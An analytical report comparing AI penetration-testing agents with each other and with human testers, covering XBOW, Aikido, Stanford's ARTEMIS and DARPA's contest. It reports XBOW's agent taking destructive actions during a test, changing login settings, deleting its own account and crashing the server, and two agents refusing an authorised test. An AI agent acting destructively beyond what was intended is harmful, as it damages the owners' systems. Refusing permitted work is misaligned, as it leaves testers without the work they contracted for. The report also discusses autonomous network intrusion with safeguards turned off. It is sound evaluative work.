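In *milestone announcements by young ai applications startups* (2026), a former security researcher who is building a company in the same field argues that XBOW's announcement misled people outside the industry. XBOW's profile showed less than $40,000 in bounties since February 2024, well below what professional bug hunters earn. De Moor told CyberScoop that the agent had earned less than it cost to run. The essay cites a colleague's estimate that 90% of XBOW's score came from cross-site scripting. Outsiders can't verify this because most of the reports are private, but it is believable because cross-site scripting is one of the few flaws that ordinary code can check well from outside. It also made up about half of XBOW's reports on Docker Hub software, even though planted secrets made other flaws easier to prove there.

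HackerOne has since separated individual researchers from companies and other groups on its leaderboard. In HackerOne's *Hacking in the Age of AI*, Prins said in 2025 that agents consistently do well on flaws with predictable behavior, while individual people still find most of the high-impact ones. The agents have improved since then. According to the essay, the leading names in early 2026 were mostly the same freelancers as before XBOW's announcement. But by October, the company Tenzai was claiming first place among research operations in HackerOne's VDPs, using an open-weight model.

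### The 28-minute match with a human tester

Ziegler also writes that XBOW's agent "matched a principal pentester's 40-hour manual assessment in 28 minutes." This 2024 comparison used 104 web-security exercises, although "assessment" would normally mean a test of a company's real systems.

According to XBOW (2024), it hired penetration-testing firms to design a set of exercises based on a list of types of flaw. All the exercises were new, so no model could have learned the solutions in training. Each contained a hidden string, or flag, that proved success when found. XBOW then hired five testers, from junior to principal, and gave them 40 hours to solve as many exercises as they could. Its agent attempted the same set without help.

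XBOW reports that its agent and the principal tester, Federico Muttis, each solved 85% of the exercises, or about 88. The next-best tester solved 59%, and the five people together solved 91 exercises. Muttis did best on the hardest exercises, followed by the agent, which beat everyone on the easy and medium ones. The result was impressive for 2024, and the flags left little doubt about who had solved which exercises.

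The comparison of times is less informative. XBOW set forty hours as the limit and didn't report when Muttis reached 85%. The agent's 28 minutes works out to 16 seconds per exercise, so it almost certainly worked on many at once. That speed is an advantage for a customer in a hurry, but it doesn't show how much computing the agent used, and XBOW didn't publish the cost.

The exercises also left out much of what made HackerOne difficult, so an agent could score 100% on them and still send companies many reports they didn't want. Every exercise contained a flaw of a known type, wrong guesses carried no penalty, and nobody had to decide whether the flaw mattered. On HackerOne, companies marked 209 of XBOW's reports as informative even after validators and staff had checked them.

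Ziegler says that adding GPT-5 later "more than doubled" the agent's performance on benchmarks and real targets. A score of 85% cannot double, so this must refer to a different test or measure. XBOW's *Mid-Year 2026 AI Model Security Research Report* (2026) compares newer models, and CyberScoop reports that GPT-5 missed 40% of the vulnerabilities in XBOW's tests while GPT-5.5 missed 10%. Outsiders would struggle to repeat the 2024 comparison with either model. XBOW published the exercises in November 2024, so newer models may have seen solutions in training. pwnkit's *how to read an ai pentest benchmark leaderboard* (2026) also reports that 39 of the 104 exercises no longer build without changes.

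Ziegler uses these results to dispute the International AI Safety Report 2026, which concluded that AI could not yet carry out fully autonomous attacks. One example is a 48-step attack in which XBOW's agent turned a minor flaw into a way to read a server's files. Ziegler concedes that the report's conclusion concerned complete intrusions, including moving through a network and stealing data, while XBOW works within a scope that people have set. Ziegler also calls all 1,060 submissions vulnerabilities and claims "no human in the loop," but mentions the human review later in the post.

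XBOW's more recent claims name specific products. By November 2026 it was reporting an attack on the Chrome browser, built in six days, that could take over a Windows computer. It was also reporting 14 vulnerabilities in SAP's business software, found with the security company Onapsis. Google and SAP can confirm or dispute these claims, as wolfSSL did for Anthropic.

The bounty record is better evidence of what the agent could do for a company than the 2024 exercises are, because the companies receiving the reports had no stake in XBOW's success and were judging flaws in their own systems. But XBOW published the totals itself, so Lbath and colleagues grade the record E1. HackerOne's posts confirm XBOW's rank but not its breakdown. HackerOne has every verdict and could publish counts by type of flaw and by whether the program paid, without revealing any company's weaknesses. The same figures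 for its leading human researchers would show whether 72% is a good rate.

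## Aikido and XBOW tested on the same two applications

XBOW's record on HackerOne can't show whether its agent is better than a rival's, because no rival attacked the same targets under the same conditions. *Comparing AI Application Security Testing Platforms* (Carettoni, 2026) announced on May 27 that the security consultancy Doyensec had run XBOW's agent and Aikido's on the same two web applications and checked every finding by hand. Aikido paid for the study. In the full report, which has the same title, Carettoni and Trummer credit Aikido with 49 real vulnerabilities and XBOW with 31, with only seven findings on both lists.

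### How Doyensec ran the comparison

Doyensec started from a public list of about 1,092 programs that people can run on their own servers. It narrowed the list to 442 web applications written in common programming languages and drew two with a random-number command, so neither Doyensec nor Aikido could pick targets that suited one of the tools. The two were Fider, which collects users' requests for new features, and Photoview, a photo gallery. Both give different users different permissions, so a tester can check whether one user can reach another's data.

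Each of the four tests cost $4,000. Doyensec found the two tools' details hard to compare, so it matched them by price, which means one may have used much more computing power than the other. Doyensec gave both tools the source code and set no time limit.

Aikido's agent could sign in through Google, and Doyensec gave it both an administrator account and an ordinary user account. XBOW did not support Google sign-in or more than one user, so it had to log in to Fider with emailed codes, using a single administrator account, as XBOW's support staff had advised. Doyensec then had to block some of Fider's URLs to stop the agent from breaking the application, and XBOW may have missed login flaws as a result.

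Doyensec had different people collect and analyze the data. A researcher checked each finding against the source code and carried out the attack where possible, and a colleague then reviewed the verdict. On Fider this took about 18 minutes per finding. The researchers knew which tool they were judging because they worked from the tools' own descriptions. A different person checked each tool's results, so a difference in strictness could have affected the comparison, though the peer review makes a large effect unlikely.

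### What each tool found

| | Aikido | XBOW |
|---|---|---|
| Real findings on Fider | 17 | 24 |
| Real findings on Photoview | 32 | 7 |
| Real findings in total | 49 | 31 |
| False findings | 2 | 1 |
| Real findings rated high or critical by Doyensec | 9 | 5 |
| Real findings rated informational by Doyensec | 8 | 8 |
| Real findings whose severity the tool rated correctly | 34 (69%) | 21 (68%) |

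Very few of either tool's findings were false. Doyensec gives false-positive rates of 4% for Aikido and 3% for XBOW, calculated by dividing false findings by real ones. Dividing by all findings instead gives the same rounded figures. The difference between the tools means little because it comes from one extra false finding. With samples this small, either tool's long-run rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 13%.

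XBOW's 3% is still good evidence for its founder's claim of 0 to 10%, because the company paying for the test had no reason to make XBOW look good. But the figure may describe XBOW's whole service rather than the agent alone. XBOW delivered the Fider report five days after the scan ended, and the report's text counted five fewer findings than its table. Doyensec couldn't tell whether this was a counting error or someone had added findings later.

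One of Aikido's two false findings shows that an agent with access to the source code can still misread it. In a finding rated high, the agent reported that an attacker could hijack the login links Fider sends by email by changing the part of a web request that names the site. Doyensec couldn't reproduce the attack and found no code in Fider that used that value to build the link.

Aikido's lead comes entirely from Photoview. On Fider, XBOW found 24 real flaws to Aikido's 17, but six of XBOW's were informational, meaning they had no significant impact. Without those, XBOW led by only 18 to 17. Seven of XBOW's Fider findings also shared a root cause, and a stricter count would merge them. On Photoview, Aikido led 32 to 7, or 24 to 5 without informational findings. Because each tool led on one of the two applications, Aikido's advertised overall lead of 58% is a poor guide to what a customer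 would see on a third.

Doyensec changed the severity of 25 of the 80 real findings, lowering 23 of them. The tools often misjudged how sensitive the exposed information was. For example, Aikido gave a high rating to a leak in Photoview that revealed only images' locations, titles and ID numbers, and Doyensec reduced it to medium. But Doyensec raised Aikido's rating of a flaw in Fider from high to critical, because it let someone without an account take over another person's account.

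### What the small overlap says about missed flaws

Doyensec didn't try to measure recall or estimate how many flaws both tools missed. The overlap between the lists allows a rough estimate of that number through capture-recapture, a method ecologists use to count fish. They mark the fish in one catch, release them, and see what share of a second catch is marked.

Aikido found 49 flaws and XBOW found 31, including 7 that Aikido also found. If Aikido found the same share of all the flaws as it did of XBOW's, the total is 49 × 31 / 7, or 217. A version of the formula for small samples, (50 × 32 / 8) − 1, gives 199. The two tools together found 73 distinct flaws, so these estimates imply that they missed well over a hundred.

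| | Found by both | Distinct flaws found | Simple estimate of total | Small-sample estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fider | 3 | 38 | 136 | about 112 |
| Photoview | 4 | 35 | 56 | about 52 |
| Both applications pooled | 7 | 73 | 217 | 199 |

None of these totals is reliable. Pooling the applications inflates the estimate, since the separate small-sample figures add up to only about 163. A few more or fewer matches would also change the result a lot. The simple formula would give 506 with three matches in all and about 109 with 14. Carettoni and Trummer looked at the overlap only briefly, and they suspect that a closer comparison of root causes would turn up more matches. For instance, both tools reported missing or badly configured security headers, but Doyensec didn't count these as a match because the lists of headers only partly overlapped.

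The method also assumes that a flaw's chance of being on one list has nothing to do with its chance of being on the other. On Fider, Aikido tended to report design weaknesses, while XBOW found more injection and cross-site scripting flaws. Tools that look for different kinds of flaws will share few findings even if few flaws remain, which makes the estimate too high. But some flaws are easy for any tool to find and neither tool can find others, which makes the estimate too low.

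The small overlap is more useful as a warning against relying on one test, which doesn't require an estimate of the total number of flaws. XBOW reported 7 of Aikido's 49 real findings (14%), and Aikido reported 7 of XBOW's 31 (23%). If a tool had a 14% chance of finding each flaw, independent of the others, it would miss all the flaws in an application with five of them 46% of the time. With a 23% chance, it would miss all five 28% of the time.

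The two tools found none of the same serious flaws in Fider. Each found three that Doyensec rated high or critical, but the three findings they shared were all rated low. A customer who bought only one of the tests would have missed three of the six serious flaws that the two tests found. With only XBOW's test, the customer would have missed the account takeover. In Photoview, by contrast, Aikido found both of the serious flaws that XBOW found, along with four others.

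Some of the difference between the lists may be chance, because Doyensec ran each tool only once on each application. At Cloudflare, repeated runs kept finding new bugs. In *From Controlled to the Wild*, Conde, Mendes and colleagues (2026) ran several agents three times each on applications with known flaws, and no setup found all of them in a single run. Combining the three runs of one setup, the open-source agent Strix with Claude Sonnet 4.6, nearly doubled the share of flaws found, and the reports stayed fairly precise. Another agent, PentAGI, used the same model but accumulated more false findings with each run. A second test with the same tool may therefore be worth buying, depending on the tool.

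PentesterLab describes a similar result from an Anthropic experiment on 15 open-source projects. Agents that coordinated their search and agents that each worked on an assigned part of the code found surprisingly few of the same flaws.

### What testing did to the application

XBOW's test disrupted Fider several times. The agent locked itself out by changing the default login method. After Doyensec blocked the address it had used to make that change, the agent deleted its own test account. The server then stopped responding twice, probably because it had run out of memory or processing power. Doyensec had to move Fider to a larger server and delete more than 4,000 database entries. Fider also sent over 4,800 emails during the test, mostly login codes and notifications, so Doyensec had to raise its limit with the email provider.

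The scan took six days, and Doyensec exchanged more than 22 emails with XBOW's support staff. XBOW's test of Photoview took about two days and ran without interruption. Aikido's tests each finished in less than nine hours and caused no reported damage, although Aikido's support staff had to help set up the Google login.

The administrator's account explains only part of the trouble. An ordinary user can't normally change how everyone logs in, but Aikido had an administrator's account too. Doyensec left the agents' request rate limits at their default settings, and says that changing them might have prevented the outages.

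On a live service, the same test could have locked out customers or sent them thousands of emails. A comparison that counts only findings ignores this risk and may favor a reckless agent. Conde and colleagues, who set out to make such comparisons more realistic, acknowledge that their method doesn't yet measure whether an agent avoids destructive actions.

XBOW now recommends using an ordinary user's account for most tests, and warns that testing with an administrator's account requires carefully blocking sensitive functions. XBOW says a separate AI model checks each command for account changes and other destructive effects before the agent runs it. It says fixed rules provide a second check, and the test pauses if the site stops responding. These measures address what went wrong on Fider, but XBOW gives no figures for how often they fail.

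Safety limits can make a test less thorough, because an agent barred from the password-reset page won't find a flaw in it. In XBOW's *Run assessment*, customers can choose a standard setting or a permissive one, which may leave lasting changes to an application's configuration. XBOW advises using the permissive setting only on a system the customer can restore.

### What the sponsor could influence

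Aikido had no part in collecting or presenting the results, according to Carettoni and Trummer, but it helped set the study's constraints. Aikido and Doyensec agreed, for example, to use Aikido's $4,000 product. Aikido could also decide whether to publish the whole study or cite only parts of it. Doyensec published its configuration files and a partly redacted list of the findings, so outsiders can repeat much of the work.

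The sponsor's right to decide whether to publish is probably the more serious problem. If several vendors each paid for an honest test on two random applications, and each published the study only if its own product won, the sponsor would come first in every published study. Frelas writes in the blog post *Aikido vs XBOW* that Aikido commissioned the benchmark because it expected to do well, and that independent research is only worth commissioning if the sponsor publishes the result. Aikido did publish this study in full, including the findings that favor XBOW, but that doesn't show what it would have done if it had lost.

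Aikido's summaries also get some of the study wrong. Doyensec uploaded the source code to XBOW, but on the page that presents the report, Frelas writes that XBOW tests "with no code context" and attributes Aikido's better results to its access to source code. Popescu's *Aikido vs XBOW*, a later summary, repeats the claim. XBOW has apparently not replied to the study in public, but according to its documentation, all users can upload source code, including users of Lightspeed, the product Doyensec tested. Aikido's customers also choose whether to connect their code, according to Aikido's *Leveraging Code and Documentation*.

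Both tools had the code, so the study can't show how much access to it helps. Aikido's agent may have used the code better, but that wouldn't explain why XBOW had more findings on Fider.

The page presenting the report also gives the number of matches across both applications as three, which is the figure for Fider alone. Frelas's blog post has the correct figures for each application. It also says that both tools had the same credentials, although XBOW had one account and Aikido had two.

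The blog post's argument about accounts is stronger but overstated. Frelas writes that a tool limited to one user can't find flaws that let one user reach another's data. XBOW may have missed some flaws because it had no second account, but Carettoni and Trummer list broken access rules among the flaws it found in Photoview. XBOW has since begun offering enterprise customers a preview of access testing with up to four additional accounts.

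### Later tests of the same software

Three other companies that sell such agents have since run them on the version of Fider that Doyensec used, and each found more flaws in it than Aikido or XBOW did. Hacktron reports 27 real flaws from a 27-minute scan that cost an estimated $350. Strobes' *Autonomous Pentesting Benchmark Report 2026* gives a total of 45. Escape's *Modern AI-powered Pentesting Tools In-Depth benchmark* covers both applications and reports 28 flaws in each when its agent had the source code.

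| Tool on Fider | Who checked the findings | Real | False | Price or estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aikido | Doyensec | 17 | 2 | $4,000 |
| XBOW | Doyensec | 24 | 1 | $4,000 |
| Hacktron | Hacktron | 27 | 4 | $350 |
| Escape | Escape | 28 | 0 | not given |
| Strobes | Strobes | 45 | 0 | about $1,100 |

The last three rows are E1 evidence and aren't comparable with the first two. Each company decided which of its findings were real and which were duplicates. Escape says its comparison with Aikido and XBOW isn't a controlled test. The later testers could also learn from Doyensec's report which kinds of flaw to look for. The costs aren't comparable either, because Strobes counts the AI credits it used, while Aikido and XBOW charge a list price.

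Hacktron's account is the most useful of the three because it includes results that make its agent look bad. The agent's severity ratings agreed with Hacktron's review 22% of the time, compared with 76% for Aikido and 71% for XBOW on the same application. The agent rated 20 findings high or critical. Hacktron kept only six of those ratings, and it rated 18 of the agent's 27 real findings low or informational.

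Hacktron also compared its results with ten security fixes that Fider's maintainers had recently made, and its agent had found eight of the flaws. This is a poor measure of recall, because maintainers can only fix flaws that someone has already found. Doyensec had sent the maintainers Aikido's and XBOW's confirmed findings on April 30, so the list may be mostly flaws that agents are good at finding.

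Strobes treats its competitors less fairly. Its comparison table lists no confirmed exploitable flaws on Fider and no account takeover for the AI platforms, although Doyensec had rated Aikido's account takeover critical. But Strobes also adds to Doyensec's results. Doyensec had noted that Aikido hadn't fully proved that an attacker could exploit a missing limit on repeated requests. Strobes reports that its agent got into an administrator's account in 189 seconds by guessing login codes, because nothing limited the number of attempts. This appears to be the same weakness, and Fider's maintainers have since fixed it.

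Escape ran its own agent with and without source code, so its results bear on Aikido's claim about source code. On Photoview, having the code raised the number of findings from 12 to 28, but the number rated high or critical stayed at seven. On Fider, the total rose from 26 to 28, and the number rated high or critical stayed at four. If this holds for other tools, a customer who withholds the code will get a shorter list but may not miss many of the worst flaws. But this is one company's result on a few applications, and equal counts don't prove that the agent found the same serious flaws both times.

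## Stanford's test of agents against ten professionals on a live network

Doyensec's study compared two agents, but a company choosing between an agent and a human tester needs to see both attack the same system under the same conditions. In 2025, Lin, Jones and colleagues ran such a test on a university's computer science network and reported it in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2026). They compared ten security professionals with six existing agents and ARTEMIS, an agent they had built. The better of two versions of ARTEMIS came second overall, with nine valid findings. An agent could evidently do much of a penetration tester's searching on a real network, but this does not show that it could replace the tester.

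### The network and the rules

According to *Conducting The First Live Enterprise Comparison Between Agents and Human Professionals* (Jones, 2025), the network belonged to Stanford and had about 8,000 machines. Nobody added flaws for the test, so the test was more realistic than the exercises on which XBOW's agent matched one human tester.

The researchers recruited the ten professionals through referrals and security groups. All held security certifications, and seven said they had found flaws that received CVE numbers. Each got a flat $2,000, a student-level account and four days of access, and could spend up to ten hours on the test. ARTEMIS ran for 16 hours, but only the first ten hours counted.

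The agents and professionals had to stay within the listed parts of the network and avoid destructive actions such as deleting data or flooding a service with traffic. A researcher watched each agent at all times and could stop it by ending the program, shutting down its machine or cutting its connection. A member of the university's IT staff also monitored the network. Lin and colleagues saw no unsafe or out-of-scope activity, so the test went much more smoothly than XBOW's test of Fider.

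The researchers worked with the university's IT staff to assess the findings, so the system's owner helped decide which ones were real. The university fixed all the confirmed flaws before publication.

### How ARTEMIS divides its work

In ARTEMIS, a supervisor agent runs the test. It starts with a long to-do list, takes notes, and hands tasks to sub-agents. A separate module writes the sub-agent's instructions for each task. When a scan turns up something interesting, the supervisor can send a sub-agent to investigate while the others keep working. ARTEMIS ran up to eight sub-agents at once and averaged nearly three.

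The notes and the to-do list address a common weakness. A review of 111 studies, reported in Markovic's *AI agents in penetration tests keep stumbling at the same spot* (2026), found that agents lose track of passwords, login sessions and routes through a network between stages of an attack. When the ARTEMIS supervisor decides it has finished, the software summarizes the supervisor's progress, clears its context and starts a new session.

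A third component, the triager, checks that each reported flaw is plausible, in scope and not a duplicate. It then tries to reproduce the flaw, and if it succeeds, it rates the severity and writes the final report. Findings that fail either step go back to the supervisor with an explanation.

The researchers tested two versions. One used GPT-5 throughout. The other used Claude Sonnet 4 for the sub-agents and switched between five models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google for the supervisor.

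### Scores and costs

Each valid finding earned points for severity and for technical complexity. Severity was worth 8 points for a critical flaw, 5 for high, 3 for medium, 2 for low and 1 for informational. For complexity, the researchers rated how hard the flaw was to detect (*D*) and to exploit (*E*), each from 1 to 10:

- If the participant exploited the flaw, complexity = *D* + *E*.
- If the participant only verified that it was there, complexity = *D* − 0.2*E*.

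For example, logging in to a server with the manufacturer's default password was rated critical, scored 3 for both *D* and *E*, and earned 14 points in total. A low-severity flaw with a *D* of 2 and an *E* of 8 earned 12 points if exploited but 2.4 if only verified.

| Rank | Participant | Valid findings | Share of submissions valid | Severity points | Complexity points | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
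| 1 | Person 1 | 13 | 100% | 44 | 67.4 | 111.4 |
| 2 | ARTEMIS, mixed models | 9 | 82% | 54 | 41.2 | 95.2 |
| 3 | Person 2 | 8 | 100% | 45 | 45.0 | 90.0 |
| 4 | Person 4 | 13 | 100% | 64 | 21.8 | 85.8 |
| 5 | Person 5 | 7 | 100% | 41 | 27.4 | 68.4 |
| 6 | Person 3 | 7 | 100% | 39 | 26.0 | 65.0 |
| 7 | ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | 6 | 55% | 29 | 24.2 | 53.2 |
| 8 | Person 8 | 4 | 100% | 29 | 24.0 | 53.0 |
| 9 | Person 9 | 5 | 83% | 24 | 24.0 | 48.0 |
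| 10 | Person 10 | 6 | 100% | 26 | 13.0 | 39.0 |
| 11 | Codex, GPT-5 | 4 | 57% | 26 | 12.6 | 38.6 |
| 12 | Person 6 | 3 | 75% | 18 | 8.4 | 26.4 |
| 13 | Person 7 | 3 | 100% | 13 | 12.4 | 25.4 |
| 14 | CyAgent, Claude Sonnet 4 | 4 | 57% | 13 | 10.6 | 23.6 |
| 15 | CyAgent, GPT-5 | 4 | 80% | 12 | 7.4 | 19.4 |

Three other agents found nothing. Claude Code and MAPTA refused the task, and Incalmo stalled while mapping the network. Codex stopped after 17 minutes, according to Jones, and both versions of CyAgent stopped within two hours.

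The harness made a large difference. GPT-5 scored 53.2 in ARTEMIS but 19.4 in CyAgent. On Cybench, a set of short security exercises, the same two combinations solved nearly equal shares, 48.6% and 45.9%. ARTEMIS's planning and note-taking probably matter more in a long search than in a short exercise with one target.

The mixed version outscored nine of the ten professionals and cost $59 an hour in model fees, about as much as the average US penetration tester earns, which Lin and colleagues put at $60. The GPT-5 version cost about $18 an hour and outscored five. Security Boulevard's *For $18 an Hour Stanford's AI Agent Bested Most Human Pen Testers* (2025) combines the GPT-5 version's price with the mixed version's rank.

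Neither comparison is complete, because the agents' costs exclude the cost of the researcher who watched them, and a salary excludes an employer's other costs and a testing firm's profit. Pay for each of the ten professionals came to $200 an hour if they worked the full ten hours. Lin and colleagues give no costs for the other agents.

### What ARTEMIS missed and where it did better

Eight of the ten people found a critical flaw that neither version of ARTEMIS reported. It involved TinyPilot, a device that lets someone operate a computer remotely through a web page. Anyone on the network could open the page and control a Windows machine without a password. ARTEMIS works by typing commands and has trouble with graphical pages. It looked up known problems with TinyPilot, reported some minor configuration errors and moved on.

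The researchers gave the GPT-5 version hints about this flaw and three others that people had found. It made five attempts at each flaw, with a different amount of help each time and a limit of two hours. It succeeded in only 8 of the 20 attempts, finding the TinyPilot flaw twice and each of the others at least once. Lin and colleagues conclude that failing to recognize promising leads holds ARTEMIS back more than a lack of technical skill does. That seems right, although more detailed hints didn't always help, and with only one attempt per flaw at each hint level, chance may explain much of the pattern.

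Agents can also stay with a bad idea for too long. SC World describes another comparison in which an agent worked for an hour, used its tools about 500 times and found nothing. A human analyst searched for hidden pages on the same target and gained full access in about five minutes.

ARTEMIS submitted more false findings than the people did. Across both versions, 15 of its 22 submissions were valid (68%), compared with 69 of the people's 71 (97%). In one case, it took the website's code for a successful request as proof that a default password had worked. The site had sent it back to the login page, which a person looking at the screen would have noticed. The triager evidently missed the mistake. Lin and colleagues don't report how many findings the triager stopped, and they didn't test ARTEMIS without it, so the triager's effect on precision is unknown.

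Working through typed commands also helped ARTEMIS with an old Dell server, whose encryption was so outdated that modern browsers refused to open its management page. The people who tried gave up, but both versions of ARTEMIS set their command-line tool to ignore the problem and got in. ARTEMIS was better than the people at following up several leads at once. Person 2 noticed a directory server worth investigating but never went back to it, while ARTEMIS exploited it immediately.

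### How the scoring rule affects the rank

Penetration tests normally favor flaws that are easy to exploit, since attackers will try those first. Lin and colleagues deliberately rewarded difficult attacks instead. Their published data make it possible to see how many of the ten people each version would have beaten under other rules:

| Rule | Mixed models | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Published total | 9 | 5 |
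| Severity points only | 9 | 4, and tied with one |
| Complexity points only | 8 | 6 |
| Number of valid findings | 8 | 4, and tied with one |
| Published total, minus 5 points per rejected submission | 7 | 2 |
| Share of submissions that were valid | 1 | 0 |

The mixed version's high rank depends more on the lack of a penalty for false findings than on how the rule balances severity and complexity, which has little effect. Deducting 3 points for each rejected submission would put the mixed version behind Person 2. The right penalty depends on how much time the customer has to check reports.

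The gap between second and fourth place may also be smaller than the published scores suggest. The paper's list of findings includes six critical flaws for Person 4, which would raise that person's severity points from the published 64 to 72 and the total to 93.8, 1.4 points behind ARTEMIS.

### Can it replace a penetration tester?

The agent outscored nine of the ten professionals, but ten is a small sample. If they were a random sample of professional testers, the result would be consistent with an agent that outscores anywhere from about 56% to nearly all professional testers. That range doesn't account for variation in the agent's own performance between runs, and each version ran only once. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the study was too small for meaningful statistical tests.

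The results also depend on the network. Many of its most serious flaws were default passwords and services that required no login, which suit an agent that can repeat the same checks on thousands of machines. A bank with a few custom-built applications might have more of the graphical pages and business rules that agents handle poorly.

A normal penetration test lasts one to two weeks. The strongest people in the study were more likely than ARTEMIS to use one flaw to get further into the network, and more time would probably have helped them do so. But ARTEMIS could also have benefited from more time, since it was still submitting findings after eight and a half hours, when all the people had stopped.

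The defenders knew about the test and approved suspicious actions they would otherwise have blocked. Neither the professionals nor the agents had to avoid detection, which is an important part of a red team's work.

The instructions may have favored the agents. Jones writes that people and agents received identical instructions, but the paper's appendices show different ones. The researchers told the professionals to give a client the best value and to judge what was worth their time. They told the agents to find, exploit and log every vulnerability they could. Professionals who followed their instructions might have skipped minor flaws that would have earned points, and the flat fee gave them no financial reason to report more.

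The researchers also built the winning agent, chose the scoring rule and emphasized the better of their two versions. Some of them work for Gray Swan, which sells AI security testing, and Jones's post about the study ends by inviting readers to schedule a demo. OpenAI supported the work with an unrestricted gift. In an appendix, the researchers say they designed a second version of ARTEMIS's harness after comparing its approach with Person 2's. They don't say whether either scored run used it, but if one did, the agent benefited from what they had learned from a competitor on the same network. In their favor, they published ARTEMIS's code and a rating for every finding, so outsiders can recalculate the ranks.

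Even a fair win wouldn't make ARTEMIS a substitute for a person, because the testers' lists of flaws overlapped little, as with Aikido and XBOW. The ten people found 49 distinct flaws between them, and most of these were each found by only one or two people. Replacing one tester with ARTEMIS would add some flaws to the list and lose others, such as the one in TinyPilot.

### Tests with newer models

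Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the Stanford test with newer models. The closest newer result is in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute, which built a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. Both models broke into it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 12 times out of 12. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, less than one hour of the mixed version of ARTEMIS.

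ARTEMIS's score is therefore a poor guide to what agents can do in late 2026. But the institute had turned off the models' safeguards, no security team was defending the network, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. The test also measured whether a model could break in, which takes only one route, while someone paying for a penetration test wants to know about as many routes as possible.

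A study by the security companies NetSPI and Synack did measure how many known flaws agents found. *AI pentesting agents still lag behind human experts* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that the companies tested 22 agent setups on five web applications between May and August and compared the results with 425 assessments by people in their training program. The best model found 44% of the known flaws, compared with 49% for entry-level testers. Both companies sell testing by people, so their commercial interest is the opposite of Gray Swan's. The models they tested also predate GPT-6.2 Astra.

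In every application, a person working with an agent found more than either did alone. In one, experts and agents each found 23 of 26 known types of flaw, and together they found all 26. But agents can also add work. When one agent analyzed an application's source code, it produced 87 findings, compared with a list of 32 known flaws, which left people at least 55 others to check. Some of those could be real flaws missing from the list.

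Contest results also suggest that people still have a role. *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that teams using AI were faster in contests run by the training company Hack The Box, but the best human team solved more challenges. *AI raises new questions about what penetration testing proves* (Pogorelec, 2026) cites research by the industry body CREST, in which 81% of testing firms that imitate specific attackers' methods had moved beyond experimenting with AI, but they gave it limited autonomy.

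## Tests where the answers are known: DARPA's contest and the vendors' benchmarks

Nobody had counted the flaws in Stanford's network before the test, so there is no record of any that every participant missed. The overlap between Aikido's and XBOW's findings gave only a very rough idea of what both had missed. Measuring recall requires a target with known flaws, and the final of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge provided one in August 2025. The seven competing systems together found 54 of its 63 planted flaws (86%). AWS, Mandiant and other companies have their own tests. Scores on such tests are good evidence about the flaws in the test but weaker evidence about other software, because whoever writes or chooses the flaws decides how hard they are to find.

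### How testers get a known set of flaws

One method is to write new flaws into a working program. The testers then know where the flaws are, and no model can have read about them in training. But an invented flaw may be easier or harder to find than one a programmer makes by accident.

Another method is to test tools on an old version of a real program, from before its developers fixed a known flaw. *HoF-Bench* (2026) does this with 95 CVEs in eight projects, including OpenSSL and curl. It uses one old version of each project and includes only flaws that its makers could verify in that version. The flaws are natural, but AISLE's AI systems found all of them first. The test therefore shows whether another tool can find what AISLE found, but not whether it can find the kinds of flaws that AISLE's systems tend to miss.

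Neither method produces a complete list of flaws, because a real program also contains flaws that nobody knows about. When an agent reports something outside the answer key, someone has to check whether the report is wrong or describes a new flaw. Recall in these tests is therefore the share of known flaws that the agent found.

### What the contest asked for

Cen Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) describe the contest in *SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC)*. They had access to the organizers' database, and some of them were organizers themselves. But many of them belong to Team Atlanta, which won the contest, and a gift from the team helped pay for the study.

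Seven of 42 entrants reached the final. Their systems ran for about 143 hours without human help, each with up to $85,000 in cloud computing and $50,000 in model credits. The 48 scored tasks used code from 24 open-source projects. In 16 tasks, the flaws could be anywhere in a project. In the other 32, the system had to determine whether a particular code change introduced a flaw. Most of the planted flaws were new but modeled on old ones.

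To prove a flaw, a system had to submit an input that made the program crash or otherwise misbehave when the organizers ran it. A proof earned up to 2 points and a working patch up to 6, because a patch saves developers more time. Systems could also judge whether 13 alerts, written in the format of conventional scanners, were real; five were false. Correctly linking a proof to its patch earned points too. Late submissions earned fewer points.

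The penalty for wrong submissions was mild. A system that got half its submissions for a task wrong lost about 6% of its points for that task. Theori, a security company, came third even though only 62% of its proofs and 32% of its patches were correct. It would have come second without the penalty.

### What the systems found and patched

| | Count | Share of the 63 planted flaws |
|---|---|---|
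| Found by at least one team | 54 | 86% |
| Patched by at least one team | 43 | 68% |
| Proved by the winner | 43 | 68% |
| Patched by the winner | 31 | 49% |
| Found by ordinary fuzzing in a later test | 34 | 54% |

The first two rows come from DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). The 68% is a share of all 63 planted flaws, although the announcement describes it as a share of the flaws identified. The teams patched 80% of the 54 flaws they found. DARPA originally gave the number of planted flaws as 70, so older accounts have lower percentages.

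The 86% is the recall of seven systems combined, but a customer would normally run only one. Team Atlanta submitted 43 correct proofs, not counting duplicates. If each was for a different planted flaw, its recall was 68%. On the same assumption, the runner-up, Trail of Bits, had a recall of 44%.

The ranking is a poor guide to which system was best at finding flaws. The team 42-b3yond-6ug submitted 41 correct proofs, almost as many as the winner, but came sixth because a bug lost it most of its points for patches. Trail of Bits and Theori stopped scoring partway through. Cen Zhang and colleagues suspect that both systems ran out of disk space on Wireshark, a network-analysis program that took up about a terabyte once compiled.

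The study's fuzzing test, which used no language model, found 30 of the 40 flaws in C code but only 4 of the 23 in Java. Fuzzing had an advantage because the researchers ran it only on the parts of each program that led to a planted flaw. The organizers also made some flaws easy to find so that they could test patching. The 22 flaws that the teams found and fuzzing didn't are therefore a better measure of what the models added. For 15 of those, though, the system had received the change that contained the flaw, which showed roughly where to look.

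Patches were harder to judge than proofs. Cen Zhang and colleagues gave two coding agents the planted flaws, with proofs, and asked them to write patches. Experts read the patches that had passed every automatic check and found that 20 of Claude Code's 53 (38%) and 26 of the other agent's 57 (46%) were wrong. One patch stopped an image library from crashing but made it produce the wrong colors at the edges of pictures. Team Atlanta and Trail of Bits did better, with 16% and 21% of their patches wrong.

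### Real flaws and the $152 task

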